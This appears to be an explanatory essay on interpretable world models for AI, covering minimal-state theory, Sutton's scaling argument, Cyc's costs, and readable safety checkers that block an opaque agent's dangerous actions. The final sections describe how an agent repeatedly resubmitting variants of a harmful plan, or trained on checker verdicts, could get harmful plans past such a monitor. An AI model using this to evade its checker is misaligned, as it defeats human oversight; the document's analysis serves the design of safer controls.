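Making a model readable can increase the memory it needs, even when the model is exact and fully learned. Rosas and colleagues analyse this starting from an *interface*, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Many world models can produce the same interface, and an agent inside a simulation could never tell them apart, so a designer can look for the smallest.

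Suppose a box contains two lamps behind shutters. A player can set each lamp on or off, or press a button that sets both at random. The player can then open one shutter, which shows whether that lamp is lit and switches both lamps off. The natural model of the box has four states, one for each on/off combination of the two lamps, and no ordinary probabilistic model with fewer states can reproduce the box's behavior exactly.

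A model that uses quasi-probabilities, which can be negative, needs only three: both lamps off, only the first on, and only the second on. It represents "both on" by giving these states the weights −1, 1 and 1. The weights sum to 1, and they correctly predict that the player will see a lit lamp behind the first shutter:

$$(-1)\times 0+1\times 1+1\times 0=1$$

The same calculation works for the second shutter. But an inspector who asked for the credence that both lamps are off would read −1. The model also couldn't simulate the lamps' hidden states, since no program can draw a state with probability −1. Rosas and colleagues show that models of this kind, unlike ordinary ones, can always be reduced to the smallest possible number of states.

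An agent tracking the box can use only what it has done and seen. Rosas and colleagues prove that the smallest model it could use to predict perfectly has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same forecasts, whatever the agent does next. For the box, this means five states, one for each of the four known settings and a fifth for when the player has pressed the random button and each lamp has a 0.5 chance of being lit. The beliefs of any agent that predicts perfectly contain at least this much information.

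A readable store may also have to hold information that the agent doesn't need for its own predictions. The random button might set the lamps independently, or it might always set them alike. The player can open only one shutter, so the difference never affects what the player sees, and the five-state model doesn't record it. That model therefore has no credence in "both lamps are lit" after the button is pressed. Such a model would also omit an injury to a bystander whom the agent never observes. If people want to ask about the injury, the designers have to store that information as well. The states also need names that people understand, and the theory doesn't supply any.

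Investigators might also want to run a model backwards to trace an accident to its cause, but only some models allow this. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose. Their results apply to models that reproduce an interface exactly, so they don't determine how much memory a readable approximation would need or how much worse an agent would perform with one.

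### The argument from scale

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who build human knowledge into AI systems eventually lose to those who use general methods and more computation. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

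Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then stalls and a method that can use more computation overtakes it. He advises researchers to build in only the means of discovering structure and to leave out, for example, simple ways of thinking about space and objects. AXIOM has both of these built in.

Sutton's essay draws a pattern from cases he chose, so it can't show that the pattern will always hold. Its chess example also counts only partly against readable models, because chess programs search using the rules of chess, which people wrote down exactly and anyone can read. Search outperformed human advice about strategy, but it depended on this explicit world model. This worked because the rules of chess are short and completely known, unlike the rules that govern a hospital or a city.

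### Cyc and the cost of writing everything down

Cyc is the best-known attempt to write down a model of the everyday world. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers common sense. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, or about 10,000 axioms per person-year. Liu (2025) reported in *Obituary for Cyc* that the project eventually accumulated about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or almost $7 per assertion.

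Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by reading once it knew enough, but Liu concludes that this breakthrough never came. Cyc was put to some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. But for each new use, the company's staff still had to interview experts and enter what they learned.

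The Cyc project also had to choose between an expressive format and one that gave fast answers. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "every Swede has a king" with "every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and not one mother. A store needs to represent that difference, as well as beliefs about beliefs, such as what one government hopes another thinks a third is planning. Lenat and Marcus explain that a logic able to express everything people can say in English makes inference far too slow, so most systems use a simpler one. They claim that Cyc works around this problem and can reason in real time, but Lenat was describing his own system.

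Cyc is strong evidence that writing a broad model by hand is slow and expensive. It is weaker evidence against readable belief stores in general, partly because Cyc reasons mainly by logic rather than with credences. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers possibly because it was a closed system. Outsiders therefore had few chances to improve it or learn which of its problems were avoidable.

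### Whether machines can do the writing

Language models can now write the structure that Cyc's staff wrote by hand, as they do for WorldCoder and PoE-World. This also weakens the argument from scale, because a language model is a general method that improves with more computation, so a system that uses one to write its world model can improve too. For example, the agent that writes Python models of puzzle games solved more games with a newer language model.

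Assertions written by a machine still take time to check. At a minute each, one person would need about 250 working years to review a store as large as Cyc's.

The other main reply to Sutton is that explicit models can need less data, and AXIOM's results support it. Needing less data is especially valuable for learning about accidents, because repeating them to train a network would be harmful. But BBF and DreamerV3 learned each game from scratch. A network that has already trained on a large part of what people have written may need only a few examples of a new task, so AXIOM's advantage over these two might not carry over to it.

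### A readable agent or a readable checker

The leading general-purpose systems of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are opaque networks. A readable model that served as the whole agent would have to compete with them at everything from programming to conversation, and every gap in the model would make the agent worse at some task. In return, people could read the credences behind all its actions. AXIOM is a small agent of this kind, and its results in ten simple games are not evidence that a much larger version could compete.

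Designers could instead let an opaque network choose the actions and use a readable model only as a checker that blocks dangerous ones. The combined system keeps most of the network's ability, because the checker doesn't have to find good plans. But the checker takes time to run and blocks some safe actions by mistake. If it wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, only about 36% of tasks with 50 actions will finish without a false alarm. As with the verifier for the storm-water tank, people can read only the checker's credences, not the network's.

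Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a safety case has to rest on an outer system of this kind. He imagines a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin, and which might pass 120 tests and fail the next one. People trust ordinary calculators because a short theory explains why they work for every pair of numbers, and Worden thinks nobody can produce such a theory for a large neural network. He goes too far in claiming that a passed test is no evidence about other cases. If the 120 tests were a random sample of later uses, passing them all would be good evidence that the error rate is below about 2.5%. But this wouldn't rule out rare disasters, or failures that somebody deliberately looks for.

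How much the checker must know depends on what the agent can do. Worden points out that a steam locomotive's safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive runs on rails. An agent that only controls the pumps of a storm-water tank likewise needs a checker that understands water levels and little else. An agent that sends emails and writes software affects people in many more ways, and Worden argues that its checker must model their social world and thoughts as well as physical events. Building that model would raise many of the difficulties Cyc faced.

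The checker also has to be reliable against an agent that keeps trying new plans. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful plans, and the agent submits up to 100 versions of a harmful plan. If the checker's errors are independent, at least one version will get through about 63% of the time. Designers can reduce this risk by halting the agent after a few blocked attempts. They also have to avoid training the agent on the checker's verdicts, since that would teach it which harmful plans the checker misses. The checker can be worse than the agent at finding plans, but it has to predict harm accurately even for the unusual plans a more capable agent would find.

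Worden wants engineers to build the checker from symbolic AI or conventional software so that they can prove things about it. When a plan involves something outside the checker's model, the checker must either block the plan or let it through unexamined. Bengio and colleagues use a neural network instead, which could answer questions about almost anything people can describe. But people could read only its probabilities and the statements offered in support. The computation that produced both would be as opaque as the agent's.
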